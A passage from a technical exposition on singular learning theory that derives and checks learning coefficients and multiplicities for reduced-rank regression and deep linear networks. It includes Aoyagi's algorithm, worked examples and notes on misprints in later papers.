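which is the rank of the Jacobian of the product. At typical points of the family, W_2 has the largest rank that W_2 W_1 = 0 allows, and the Jacobian's rank equals c(k). The loss then grows quadratically in every direction that leaves the solution set, so the local learning coefficient is exactly c(k)/2.

This also explains two of the local coefficients in the earlier example with outer widths 3 and 10, two hidden units and r = 1. The excess widths are 2, 1 and 9, which give c(0) = 2 and c(1) = 9. Adding 12 to each for the 12 separate squares, then halving, gives 7 and 21/2.

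Drton and Plummer point out that the difficulties treated by Watanabe's theory arise where the Jacobian does not have maximal rank. At the origin, where both matrices are zero, its rank is zero. Near such a point the region of small loss extends well beyond the tube, so λ_0 could be less than half the codimension, as λ is for w_1² w_2⁴.

Kurumadani gives a statistical example, a mixture of two binomial distributions with three parameters. Near the optimum, in suitable coordinates, the loss behaves like θ_1² + 8θ_2⁴, and the third parameter has no effect when θ_1 and θ_2 are both zero. The solution set is a line of codimension 2, so the upper bound on λ is 1. But keeping the loss below ε restricts θ_1 to a range proportional to √ε and θ_2 to a wider range, proportional to ε^(1/4). The volume is therefore proportional to ε^(3/4), and λ = 3/4.

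Ruling this out for reduced-rank regression requires a matching lower bound, and resolution of singularities supplies one. Hironaka's theorem guarantees a change of variables after which, in each of finitely many coordinate patches (charts), both the loss and the Jacobian determinant of the change are monomials times functions that are never zero. Suppose that a coordinate u appears in the loss with exponent κ and in the determinant with exponent τ. Its contribution to the zeta function is

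∫ u^(κz + τ) du = 1/(κz + τ + 1),

with u running from 0 to 1, so it has a pole at −(τ + 1)/κ. Lin states the resulting rule: λ is the smallest value of (τ + 1)/κ, and within a chart the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that attain it. Over several charts, m is the largest such number. For the binomial mixture, one of Kurumadani's charts has loss u_1⁴ u_2² and determinant u_1² u_2, apart from nonvanishing factors. The two ratios are 3/4 and 1, and no other chart gives anything below 3/4.

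The theorem does not give a convenient change of variables for a particular model. Hirose notes that finitely many blow-ups, the standard changes of variables for this purpose, can always resolve a polynomial, but that it is unclear in general whether a specific algorithm will resolve a specific polynomial.

### One hidden unit

With one hidden unit and B = 0, polar coordinates are enough. W_1 is a row a with d_0 entries and W_2 is a column b with d_2 entries. The entries of their product are all the products b_i a_j, so

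‖W_2 W_1‖² = |a|² |b|².

Integrate over |a| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 1. The zeta function splits into an integral over a and an integral over b. If ρ is the length of a, and S_n is the area of the unit sphere in n dimensions (with S_1 = 2), then

∫ |a|^(2z) da = S_(d_0) ∫ ρ^(2z + d_0 − 1) dρ = S_(d_0) / (2z + d_0),

where ρ runs from 0 to 1. The integral over b has the same form, so

ζ(z) = S_(d_0) S_(d_2) / [(2z + d_0)(2z + d_2)].

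The poles are at −d_0/2 and −d_2/2. The pole nearer to zero gives λ = min(d_0, d_2)/2, with m = 1 if the widths differ and m = 2 if they are equal, since the poles then coincide. For d_0 = d_2 = 1, the zeta function is 4/(2z + 1)², as in the network with two weights.

If B is not zero, then r = 1 and the excess hidden width is zero. Block elimination leaves only squares, so λ = (d_0 + d_2 − 1)/2 and m = 1. This completes the proof for one hidden unit. The result agrees with the count by rank, where c(0) = d_0 and c(1) = d_2 when r = 0.

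The calculation is an instance of a product rule that Hirose proves in the same way. When a loss is a product of two factors in separate variables, λ is the smaller of the two factors' coefficients. If the coefficients are equal, the multiplicities add.

Treating the units of a wider hidden layer separately gives an upper bound on the learning coefficient, but the bound can be too high. Let a_j be the incoming weights of unit j and b_j its outgoing weights. For B = 0, the loss is at most d_1 times the sum of |a_j|² |b_j|² over all units, and the sum rule gives this sum the coefficient d_1 min(d_0, d_2)/2. For 5-3-5 that is 7.5, which exceeds the true value by 1. The bound does not account for solutions in which several units contribute nonzero matrices b_j a_j that cancel one another. For example, when W_1 has rank 1 in the 5-3-5 network, all three rows a_j can be nonzero multiples of one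 vector, and the columns b_j then only have to satisfy one linear relation.

Lin's method of Newton polyhedra, which uses only the exponents of the monomials in the equations, also gives 7.5. The method is guaranteed to be exact only under a nondegeneracy condition, and Aoyagi notes that the singularities of reduced-rank regression do not satisfy it.

### Blow-ups for wider hidden layers

Aoyagi and Watanabe obtained the formula for any hidden width by repeated blow-ups. A blow-up resembles a change to polar coordinates, but one of the original coordinates replaces the radius. To blow up the set where x_1, …, x_n are all zero, we substitute x_1 = v and x_i = v x_i′ for every other i. The Jacobian determinant of this substitution is v^(n−1), the same power that the radius has in n-dimensional polar coordinates. The substitution gives one chart, which covers the points where x_1 has the largest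 absolute value, and each of the other coordinates has a similar chart.

For W_2 W_1 = 0 with widths Δ_0, Δ_1 and Δ_2, we blow up the set W_1 = 0, where every W_2 gives a solution. Kurumadani explains that such a centre can be necessary because, if the solution set extends along a line, a blow-up centred at a single point of it does not produce monomials. The blow-up has Δ_0 Δ_1 charts, one for each entry of W_1. They are all alike, because renumbering the inputs and hidden units can move any entry to the top-left corner. In the chart for the top-left entry, W_1 = v W_1′, where W_1′ has a 1 in the top-left corner, a row p to its right, a column q beneath it and a matrix S in the remaining entries.

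Let b be the first column of W_2 and C the rest. Then

W_2 W_1′ = [b + Cq, bp + CS].

Replace b by the new coordinate a = b + Cq, so that b = a − Cq. The second block becomes ap + C(S − qp). Replace S by D = S − qp as well. Both replacements are shifts, so they do not change volumes. The term ap vanishes with a, and the rule for combinations of functions removes it. The loss is then comparable to

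v² (‖a‖² + ‖CD‖²),

and the determinant is v^(Δ_0 Δ_1 − 1).

This leaves ‖CD‖², the loss of a network with widths Δ_0 − 1, Δ_1 − 1 and Δ_2 and true matrix zero. The factor v² has coefficient Δ_0 Δ_1/2, the vector a has coefficient Δ_2/2, and the sum and product rules combine them:

λ_0(Δ_0, Δ_1, Δ_2) = min{ Δ_0 Δ_1/2, Δ_2/2 + λ_0(Δ_0 − 1, Δ_1 − 1, Δ_2) }.

If the two expressions are equal, m is one more than the multiplicity of the smaller network. Otherwise, m is the multiplicity associated with the smaller expression.

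The product rule requires coordinates that fill a box. The new coordinates do not, but their region contains a small box around the origin and lies within a larger one. Both boxes have the same λ and m, so the region does too. Multiplying C and D by a common nonzero factor t multiplies ‖CD‖² by t⁴, which leaves local learning coefficients unchanged. Every neighbourhood of the origin therefore contains scaled copies of all the solutions, so the local learning coefficient is smallest at the origin. This scaling argument avoids a search for the points with the smallest coefficient, which Lin describes as a difficult problem in general.

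Applying the step k times and then choosing the first expression gives

[kΔ_2 + (Δ_0 − k)(Δ_1 − k)]/2 = c(k)/2.

The process ends when one of the shrinking widths reaches zero, so the values of k are exactly the possible ranks of W_1. Hence λ_0 is half the smallest codimension. The parabola has at most two integer minimizers, so m, which equals the number of minimizers, is 1 or 2. Together with block elimination, this proves the theorem for every true rank.

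For 5-3-5 with r = 0, the smaller networks have widths 4-2-5 and 3-1-5. The one-unit result gives λ_0 = 3/2 for 3-1-5. For 4-2-5, the two expressions are 8/2 = 4 and 5/2 + 3/2 = 4, so λ_0 = 4, and the tie makes m = 2. For 5-3-5, the two expressions are 15/2 and 5/2 + 4 = 13/2, so λ = 13/2 with m = 2.

The recursion works because v² multiplies every term, so a blow-up returns a problem of the same form. Aoyagi (2010) applies the same blow-ups and elimination to matrix products that arise from three-layer networks with tanh units and from mixtures of normal distributions. One of those matrices contains powers of its parameters, so different terms acquire different powers of v. Every stage then needs further blow-ups, and in general the calculation yields only upper bounds, which Aoyagi conjectures to be exact.

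## Computing the coefficient for a deep linear network

Aoyagi's 2024 theorem gives λ and m for a linear network of any depth. As with two matrices, λ is the sum of r(d_0 + d_L − r)/2 and λ_0, the coefficient of a network with widths Δ_0, …, Δ_L whose true matrix is zero. Only the narrowest layers affect λ_0, so most of the computation is identifying them. The assumptions are the same as for reduced-rank regression.

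### The algorithm

Aoyagi defines a set S of layers by conditions on their excess widths. The following steps find it and then compute λ and m.

1. Subtract r from every width and sort the excess widths from smallest to largest.
2. If one of them is zero, then λ = r(d_0 + d_L − r)/2 and m = 1, and there is nothing more to do.
3. Otherwise, put the layers with the two smallest excess widths into S. Let T be the sum of the excess widths in S, and let k be the number of layers in S minus one. At this point k = 1.
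4. Look at the next smallest excess width. If it is at most T/k, add its layer to S, update T and k, and repeat this step. If it is larger than T/k, or if no layers remain, S is complete.
5. Compute a = T − k(⌈T/k⌉ − 1), where ⌈T/k⌉ is T/k rounded up to a whole number. This is the remainder when T is divided by k, except that a = k when the division is exact.

The result is

λ = r(d_0 + d_L − r)/2 + T²/(4k) + a(k − a)/(4k) − (1/4) Σ Δ_i²

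m = a(k − a) + 1,

where the sum runs over the layers in S. (The letter k stood for a rank in the previous section.)

Aoyagi requires S to satisfy three conditions: every excess width in S is smaller than every excess width outside it, T ≥ kΔ_i for each layer in S, and T < kΔ_i for each layer outside S. The test in step 4 comes from the second condition. If we add a layer of excess width w, the sum becomes T + w and k becomes k + 1, so the condition for the new layer is T + w ≥ (k + 1)w, which simplifies to T ≥ kw.

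Only one set of layers passes the test. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that the sum of the l + 1 smallest widths, minus l times the largest of them, never increases as l grows, so once one layer fails, all wider layers fail too. Layers of equal width either all pass or all fail. If a layer's width equals T/k exactly, adding it to the set changes neither λ nor m.

Step 2 is a shortcut, since the general formula gives the same answer when an excess width is zero. For computer code, Aoyagi's second form of the result is convenient because it avoids rounding errors. With M = ⌈T/k⌉,

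λ_0 = [Ma + (M − 1)T − Σ Δ_i²] / 4,

and everything inside the brackets is a whole number.

### Checking the formula on simple networks

With a single weight matrix, S contains both layers and k = a = 1. Then λ_0 = Δ_0 Δ_1/2, and adding r(d_0 + d_1 − r)/2 gives d_0 d_1/2. This is half the parameter count, as expected for ordinary linear regression.

With two matrices, S contains all three layers exactly when T is at least twice the largest excess width. This is the triangle condition of the balanced case. Then k = 2 and

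λ_0 = (Δ_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2)²/8 − (Δ_0² + Δ_1² + Δ_2²)/4 + a(2 − a)/8.

Multiplying out the first two terms gives the balanced formula for true rank zero. If T is odd, a = 1, so the last term is 1/8 and m = 2. If T is even, a = 2, so the last term is 0 and m = 1. These values match the parity rule. When the triangle condition fails, S contains only the two narrower layers, and the formula gives half the product of their excess widths, with m = 1. The theorem therefore reproduces all the cases for reduced-rank regression.

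A chain of L single weights gives a check at every depth. If the true coefficient is zero, the loss is (w_1 w_2 ⋯ w_L)² up to a constant, and its zeta function is a product of L identical integrals:

ζ(z) = [2/(2z + 1)]^L

when each weight runs from −1 to 1. The pole at −1/2 has order L, so λ = 1/2 and m = L. In the algorithm, all L + 1 excess widths equal 1, which gives k = L, T = L + 1 and a = 1. The formulas then also give λ = 1/2 and m = L.

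### Widths 7-7-7-8-102

Consider a network with 7 inputs, hidden layers of 7, 7 and 8 units, 102 outputs and true rank 2. The excess widths are 5, 5, 5, 6 and 100. The first two have T = 10 and k = 1, so T/k = 10 and the third 5 joins S. Now T/k = 15/2 = 7.5, and the 6 joins as well. With four layers in S, T = 21, k = 3 and T/k = 7. The last excess width, 100, is greater than 7, so S is complete.

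Since 21 is a multiple of 3, a = 3 and m = 1. The squares in S add up to 25 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 111, and

λ_0 = 441/12 + 0 − 111/4 = 36.75 − 27.75 = 9.

The first part of λ is 2(7 + 102 − 2)/2 = 107, so λ = 116.

Almost all of this comes from the large output layer, which is not in S. Each output adds r/2 = 1 to the first part of λ. If the wide layer is a hidden layer instead, so that the widths are 7-7-7-102-8, the excess widths are the same and λ_0 is still 9. But the first part falls to 2(7 + 8 − 2)/2 = 13, so λ = 22, even though the number of weights rises from 970 to 1,628. λ would still be 22 if the hidden layer of 102 units had 1,000, because the formula does not depend on the width of a hidden layer outside S.

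The table lists some further values for testing an implementation. The first two rows repeat examples from the sections on reduced-rank regression.

| Widths | r | Excess widths in S | k | T | a | λ_0 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2-10 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 5-3-5 | 0 | 3, 5, 5 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 10-10-10-10 | 3 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 3 | 28 | 1 | 16.5 | 42 | 3 |
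| 2-2-2-2-2 | 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 7-7-8-9-12-13 | 0 | 7, 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 31 | 1 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 3 |
| 5-5-6-6-6-6 | 0 | 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 34 | 4 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 7-7-7-8-102 | 2 | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 9 | 116 | 1 |
| 7-7-7-102-8 | 2 | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 9 | 22 | 1 |

### A misprint in the choice of S

Anyone who programs the theorem from a later paper should check the condition on the layers outside S. Aoyagi requires T to be less than k times the excess width of every layer outside S, so it must be less than k times the smallest of these widths. The restatement in the appendix of *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), a benchmark for sampling algorithms, uses the largest instead in its third condition. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) uses the smallest, as Aoyagi's condition requires.

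The difference matters for 7-7-7-8-102. Take S to be the three layers of excess width 5, so that T = 15 and k = 2. The largest excess width outside is 100, and 15 < 200, so this set satisfies Hitchcock and Hoogland's conditions. It fails Aoyagi's, because the 6 is also outside and 15 is not less than 12. Using it anyway gives a = 1 and

λ_0 = 225/8 + 1/8 − 75/4 = 9.5,

with m = 2, instead of 9 with m = 1. The correct set of four layers satisfies the misprinted conditions too, so what a program returns would depend on the order in which it tries the sets. One that starts with small sets would return 9.5. It is safer to follow Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, who take the largest set of narrowest layers for which T ≥ kΔ_i holds inside the set.

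The misprint can't have affected Hitchcock and Hoogland's own results, because all layers in each of their networks have the same width. S then contains every layer, so no condition on layers outside S is needed.

Including too many layers in S causes a larger error. In this example, adding the layer of excess width 100 to S gives λ_0 = −1,612.5, which is impossible because λ_0 can't be negative. With less extreme widths, the wrong result can look plausible, as it did when we applied the balanced formula to an unbalanced network.

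### Half the codimension at any depth

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found Aoyagi's formula complicated and set out to understand it. They proved that λ is half the codimension of the solution set at every depth, as it is for two matrices. They call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because λ can be smaller than half the codimension for other losses.

They prove equality by computing the codimension with methods from algebra and topology and showing that half of it equals Aoyagi's λ. They do not prove the lower bound on λ separately, so for more than two matrices that bound depends on Aoyagi's theorem. The agreement is still good evidence that the formula is right, since the two calculations have little in common.

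The codimension of a set with true rank r is r(d_0 + d_L − r) plus the codimension for a zero product with widths Δ_0, …, Δ_L. To find the latter, we can extend the count by rank that worked for two matrices. Let R_i be the rank of the partial product W_i ⋯ W_1, with R_0 = Δ_0 and R_L = 0. The matrix W_i affects the product only through what it does to the image of the earlier matrices, a space of dimension R_(i−1). On this space it acts as a Δ_i × R_(i−1) matrix, which needs to have rank R_i. This costs (R_(i−1) − R_i)(Δ_i − R_i) dimensions, so the family of solutions with these ranks has codimension

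Σ (R_(i−1) − R_i)(Δ_i − R_i),

where i runs from 1 to L. For L = 2, this is the codimension c(R_1) from the previous section. The codimension of the whole solution set is the smallest value over all possible sequences of ranks.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi reach an equivalent minimization from a finer classification of the solutions. They first arrange the widths in increasing order. The input then has Δ_0 dimensions, and since the product is zero, each of them has to be lost at one of the L matrices. Let e_i be the number lost at matrix i, so that R_i = Δ_0 − e_1 − … − e_i. The problem is to choose non-negative whole numbers e_1, …, e_L with sum Δ_0 that minimize

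Σ e_i (e_1 + … + e_i + Δ_i − Δ_0).

This is a quadratic integer program, meaning that the unknowns are whole numbers and the function is quadratic. In general such problems can be hard to solve, but this one becomes simple after completing the square. Let h_i = Δ_i + e_i. Then twice the codimension is

h_1² + … + h_L² − (Δ_0² + Δ_1² + … + Δ_L²).

We have L columns of blocks with heights Δ_1, …, Δ_L, and we want to place Δ_0 loose blocks on top so that the sum of the squares of the final heights h_1, …, h_L is as small as possible. Moving a loose block to a column that is at least two blocks lower always reduces the sum. We therefore put the loose blocks on the lowest columns, making those columns as level as possible.

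S consists of the narrowest layer, which supplies the loose blocks, and the k layers whose columns are low enough to take part. These k columns end with T blocks in total, so their average height is T/k. Every other column starts higher than T/k and receives no blocks. Since blocks cannot be split, a of the k columns end at height ⌈T/k⌉ and the other k − a end one block lower. The squares of these heights add up to T²/k + a(k − a)/k. Subtracting the squares of the excess widths in S gives twice the codimension, and dividing by 4 gives Aoyagi's λ_0.

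In the five-width example, there are 5 loose blocks and columns of height 5, 5, 6 and 100. The blocks raise the first three columns to 7, so twice the codimension is 3 × 49 − 111 = 36. The codimension is therefore 18, and λ_0 = 9. If the 6 is left out of S, all 5 blocks go on the two columns of height 5. The first three columns then have heights 8, 7 and 6, which is less level than 7, 7 and 7. In general, leaving out a layer that belongs in S never makes λ_0 too small.

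For the widths 7-7-8-9-12-13, which Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also work out, there are 7 loose blocks. Six of them raise the columns of height 7, 8 and 9 to 10, and the seventh can go on any of these columns. Twice the codimension is 121 + 100 + 100 − 243 = 78, so the codimension is 39 and λ_0 = 19.5.

Codimensions are whole numbers, so λ is a multiple of 1/2 at every depth. Any other value means the calculation contains an error.

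### The order of the layers

When B = 0, the order of the layers does not affect λ or m. This is clear from Aoyagi's formula, which then depends only on the collection of widths, but it is less clear from the geometry. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi compare networks with widths 2-2-3 and 2-3-2, which have 10 and 12 parameters. The set of parameters with zero product has three pieces for 2-2-3, of codimension 4, 4 and 6, and two pieces for 2-3-2, both of codimension 4. In both cases, the smallest codimension is 4 and two pieces attain it.

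The count by rank explains part of this. Suppose that the first layer is the narrowest, so that no rank can exceed the width of a later layer. Take two neighbouring layers of widths u and v, and suppose that the rank goes from A to x at the first of them and from x to C at the second. Together they cost

(A − x)(u − x) + (x − C)(v − C).

If we exchange the two widths and also the two drops in rank, A − x and x − C, the rank in between becomes A + C − x. Multiplying out shows that the contribution to the codimension stays the same, so each family of solutions has a counterpart of equal codimension in the reordered network. For 2-2-3, the families with R_1 = 0, 1 and 2 have codimension 4, 4 and 6, and for 2-3-2 the values are the same in reverse order. The family of codimension 6 is a separate piece in the first network but lies on the boundary of a larger piece in the second.

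If the narrowest layer is in the middle, exchanging the drops could require a rank larger than the width of a layer, so the simple argument doesn't work as it stands. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's theorem covers every order.

When B is not zero, λ_0 and m still don't depend on the order of the widths, but the first part of λ depends on the input and output widths. For true rank 2 and widths 7, 7, 7, 8 and 102, λ is smallest when the network has 7 inputs and 7 outputs, where it equals 12 + 9 = 21.

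### The number of largest pieces and the multiplicity

For two matrices, m equals the number of families with the smallest codimension. This does not hold in general for networks with four or more matrices.

The pieces of largest dimension correspond to the best arrangements of the blocks. Each arrangement is a choice of which a of the k columns end one block higher, so there are "k choose a" pieces. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove this formula, which holds for every true rank. The multiplicity is a(k − a) + 1.

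| k | a | Largest pieces | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | k | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 or 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | 10 | 7 |

Since k is at most L, the two numbers are equal for every network with up to three weight matrices. They are also equal at any depth if a is 1, k − 1 or k.

The number m can differ from the number of largest pieces of the set where the product of the matrices is B. The smallest example has four 2 × 2 matrices and B = 0. In each largest piece, two of the matrices are singular and the other two are arbitrary. The first singular matrix has a one-dimensional image, which any matrices in between must map into the kernel of the second. This condition and the two singularity conditions each reduce the dimension by one, so the codimension is 3 and λ = 3/2. There are six largest pieces, one for each choice of the two singular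 matrices, but m = 5.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi write that they know of no simple relationship between the two numbers. There is no general reason for them to be equal, because the multiplicity counts coordinates within a single chart of a resolution of singularities, not pieces of the solution set. The count of pieces is also algebraic, so one piece can have several disconnected parts over the real numbers. For example, the hyperbola ab = t has two branches but counts as one piece.

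Their paper omits the final 1 from the multiplicity, giving an expression equal to a(k − a). This can't be right, because a(k − a) is zero whenever k divides T, and the multiplicity is the order of a pole, which is at least 1. The scalar model y = abx + noise with true value zero also confirms Aoyagi's version. It has k = 2 and a = 1, so a(k − a) = 1, but direct integration gave m = 2, which matches a(k − a) + 1.

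### Networks with biases

Many networks add a bias vector b_i in each layer, so that layer i computes W_i times its input plus b_i. The output is then W_L ⋯ W_1 x + c, where

c = b_L + W_L b_(L−1) + … + W_L ⋯ W_2 b_1.

Aoyagi uses c as a coordinate in place of b_L. For fixed values of the other parameters this is a shift, so it does not change volumes. If the true function has the offset c*, the excess loss is comparable to

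‖W_L ⋯ W_1 − B‖² + ‖c − c*‖².

The second term is a sum of d_L separate squares and shares no coordinates with the first, so the biases add d_L/2 to λ and leave m unchanged. With biases, the network with widths 7-7-7-8-102 and true rank 2 has λ = 116 + 51 = 167, and the one with widths 7-7-7-102-8 has λ = 22 + 4 = 26.

The biases of the hidden layers have no effect on λ, because they enter the loss only through c. A network with a bias only in the output layer therefore has the same coefficient. But if the hidden layers have biases and the output layer has none, c can't vary freely, and the theorem does not apply.

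With biases, the condition on the inputs is also slightly stronger. The covariance matrix of x must be positive definite, whereas without biases only E[x xᵀ] must be. For instance, if one input always has the same nonzero value, its weights and the offset can't be determined separately from the data.

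## Comparing the coefficient with half the parameter count

In a deep linear network, λ is half the codimension of the solution set, so the gap P/2 − λ is half the dimension of that set. The gap measures how much freedom the weights still have once their product is fixed.

### Two sources of the gap

A network with widths 5-3-5 has 30 weights, so P/2 = 15. It can represent every 5 × 5 matrix of rank at most 3, and the matrices of rank exactly 3 form a set of dimension 3(5 + 5 − 3) = 21. The other 9 dimensions correspond to the invertible 3 × 3 matrices G, since inserting G⁻¹G between the layers doesn't change the product. These 9 dimensions lower λ by 4.5, from 15 to 10.5, and we can call this reduction the basis-change part of the gap.

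A true rank below 3 lowers λ further, down to 6.5 when B = 0. This is the low-rank part. It can't be negative, because the solution set for an exceptional B never has a smaller dimension than the solution set for a typical one. The basis-change part is the same at every true rank:

| True rank r | P/2 − λ | Basis-change part | Low-rank part | λ divided by P/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.70 |
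| 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.43 |

A linear network whose smallest width is q can represent all matrices of rank up to q, so the basis-change part is P/2 − q(d_0 + d_L − q)/2. If all hidden layers have the same width h, and h is at most d_0 and d_L, this equals (L − 1)h²/2, which is half the number of entries in the inserted matrices. In other networks, counting the entries of G can give the wrong number. For example, if a hidden layer is wider than the input, some of its outgoing weights act on directions that no input produces, so they can also change without affecting the network's output.

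Either part can account for most of the gap between P/2 and λ. A network with widths 100-1-100 has P/2 = 100 and λ = 99.5 when r = 1, so the basis-change part is only 0.5. When B = 0, λ falls to 50, so the low-rank part is 49.5. A network with widths 5-5-5 has P/2 = 25 and a basis-change part of 12.5. Setting B = 0 lowers its λ from 12.5 to 9.5, so the low-rank part is only 3.

### Wider hidden layers

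With five inputs, five outputs and one hidden layer, P/2 = 5d_1 grows without limit as we add hidden units. The coefficient stops growing at 12.5:

| Hidden units d_1 | P/2 | λ for r = 0 | λ for r = 3 | Ratio to P/2 for r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 25 | 9.5 | 12 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 35 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 45 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
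| 100 | 500 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.025 |

λ stays at 12.5, the coefficient of ordinary linear regression, once d_1 + r reaches 10. It already equals 12.5 when d_1 + r = 9, but with multiplicity m = 2.

For B = 0, comparing the dimension of the solution set at each rank of W_1 explains the threshold. Lowering the rank from 5 to 4 removes 5 of the 25 equations on W_2 but also removes d_1 − 4 dimensions from the choice of W_1. The solution set gains one dimension with 8 hidden units, keeps the same dimension with 9, and loses dimensions with 10 or more. In a wide network, the solutions that take up the most volume are therefore those where all 25 entries of the product can vary independently.

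The ratio in the last column of the table falls because P/2 grows faster than λ, which nearly doubles between 3 and 100 hidden units. Widening the layer also removes the reduction in λ from a low true rank. With 3 hidden units, λ is 4 lower for r = 0 than for r = 3, but with 9 or more it is the same for both.

Depth doesn't change this limit if all the hidden layers are wide enough. When every hidden width satisfies d_i + r ≥ d_0 + d_L, the general theorem gives λ = d_0 d_L/2 for any number of layers. For example, a network with widths 5-10-10-10-5 and B = 0 has λ = 12.5.

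### Deeper networks of equal width

Extra layers can lower λ if they are narrow enough. When B = 0, adding a second hidden layer of 3 units to the 5-3-5 network (making it 5-3-3-5) lowers λ from 6.5 to 4.5, although P/2 rises from 15 to 19.5. A second hidden layer of 10 units would leave λ at 6.5.

Adding a hidden layer of any width never raises λ for the same B. In the picture of loose blocks on columns, a layer that is not the narrowest adds a column, and leaving that column empty gives the old value, so the minimum can't rise. A new narrowest layer reduces the number of loose blocks, which doesn't raise the minimum either.

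The effect of depth is easiest to isolate when all layers have the same width d. Let δ = d − r. All L + 1 excess widths equal δ, so every layer belongs to the set S in Aoyagi's theorem, with k = L and T = (L + 1)δ. The two main terms of λ_0 are

(L + 1)²δ²/(4L) − (L + 1)δ²/4 = δ²(L + 1)/(4L).

Adding the remainder term and the contribution of the true matrix gives

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [δ²(L + 1) + a(L − a)]/(4L),

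where a is the remainder when δ is divided by L, or L if the division is exact. Once L is at least δ, a = δ, and the second term equals δ(δ + 1)/4 regardless of depth.

For width 10 the formula gives:

| Weight matrices L | P/2 | λ for r = 0 | m for r = 0 | λ for r = 5 | λ for r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 37.5 | 1 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 200 | 31.5 | 5 | 45.5 | 50 |
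| 5 | 250 | 30 | 1 | 45 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 27.5 | 1 | 45 | 50 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 27.5 | 901 | 45 | 50 |

The rank of the partial products for B = 0 explains why λ stops decreasing as matrices are added. With one matrix, the rank must fall from 10 to 0 in a single step, which requires 100 conditions. With two matrices, the minimum is 25 + 50 = 75 conditions, reached when each matrix lowers the rank by 5. With ten matrices, each can lower the rank by 1. The first drop requires 1 condition, the second 2, and so on up to 10, for a total of 55, and λ is half of this, 27.5. Any further matrices can be invertible, which adds no conditions, and they don't make it possible to reach rank 0 with fewer than 55.

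Increasing depth lowers λ_0 from δ²/2 to δ(δ + 1)/4, which is still more than half its original value, and the second matrix accounts for more than half of this decrease. If the true rank is one below full, δ = 1 and both expressions equal 1/2, so depth has no effect on λ. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also observe that the codimension for equal widths and r = 0 depends mainly on width and is not very sensitive to depth. They find that for a fixed number L of matrices and large d, the codimension approaches (L + 1)d²/(2L), so λ ranges from about 3d²/8 for two matrices to about d²/4 for many.

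When B has full rank, δ = 0, so λ = d²/2 at every depth. The whole gap then comes from basis changes and equals (L − 1)d²/2, and the ratio of λ to P/2 is 1/L. Even when B = 0, basis changes account for most of the gap in a deep network. At 100 layers of width 10, they contribute 4,950 of the total 4,972.5, and the low rank contributes the other 22.5. A very small ratio is therefore mainly due to the freedom to change basis at each hidden layer.

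### The multiplicity keeps growing

For L at least δ, the multiplicity is m = δ(L − δ) + 1, so if δ is positive, it keeps growing linearly with depth after λ has become constant. The volume of near-optimal weights then contains a power of log(1/ε) that grows with depth, so the exponent λ describes the volume well only when ε is extremely small.

For the earlier chain of L single weights with loss (w_1 ⋯ w_L)², we can calculate the volume exactly. If each weight is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, the quantities −log|w_i| have independent exponential distributions, so the fraction of the box with loss below ε is

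√ε (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(L−1)/(L − 1)!), where x = ½ log(1/ε).

At ε = 10^(−6), this fraction is 0.1% for one weight and 84% for ten, although both chains have λ = 1/2. For ten weights, the volume near this ε shrinks roughly like ε^0.06, and the effective exponent is still only about 0.46 near ε = 10^(−87). Comparing λ alone would therefore miss the difference between the two chains at any practical error.

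### Published plots of λ against depth

Lau and colleagues plot theoretical values of λ for many randomly generated linear networks with 2 to 800 layers. They draw each width at random from 100 to 2,000 and the true rank from zero to the smallest width. In their plot, λ decreases with depth even though the parameter count increases. They also point to further examples in Aoyagi's 2024 paper. Furman and Lau show a similar plot.

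As depth increases along the horizontal axis of such a plot, the smallest width tends to fall, because it is the minimum of more random widths. It averages about 575 for two weight matrices, which have three widths, and about 102 for 800 matrices. The average true rank falls with it, from about 288 to 51.

A rough calculation separates the effects of depth, true rank and layer width. If every layer has width 1,050, the middle of the range, and r = 288, going from 2 to 800 weight matrices lowers λ from about 479,000 to 406,000, or 15%. If r also falls to 51, λ is about 302,000. In a network with 800 matrices and typical random widths, the two narrowest layers alone keep λ_0 below about 1,400. With outer widths of 1,050 and r = 51, λ would then be less than 54,000. Most of the decrease in a plot of this kind therefore comes from narrower bottlenecks and lower true ranks. Under the formula,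 depth also has a separate but much smaller effect.

Lau and colleagues also plot the multiplicities and conclude from the values above 1 that most of the networks are singular. In fact, all of them are singular, because every network in the plot has at least two matrices. A model with multiplicity 1 can still be singular. For example, the network with five 10 × 10 matrices and B = 0 has m = 1, but its λ is 30 and P/2 is 250.

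Aoyagi connects the coefficients of deep linear networks with double descent, which the paper describes as a simultaneous decrease in training and generalization error. The formulas fit this description better for depth than for width. Adding layers can lower λ, but with two weight matrices, widening the hidden layer never lowers λ and raises it until it reaches its limit. An upper limit on λ can explain why a larger model need not generalize worse, but if the model grows only in width, a decrease in generalization error needs another explanation.

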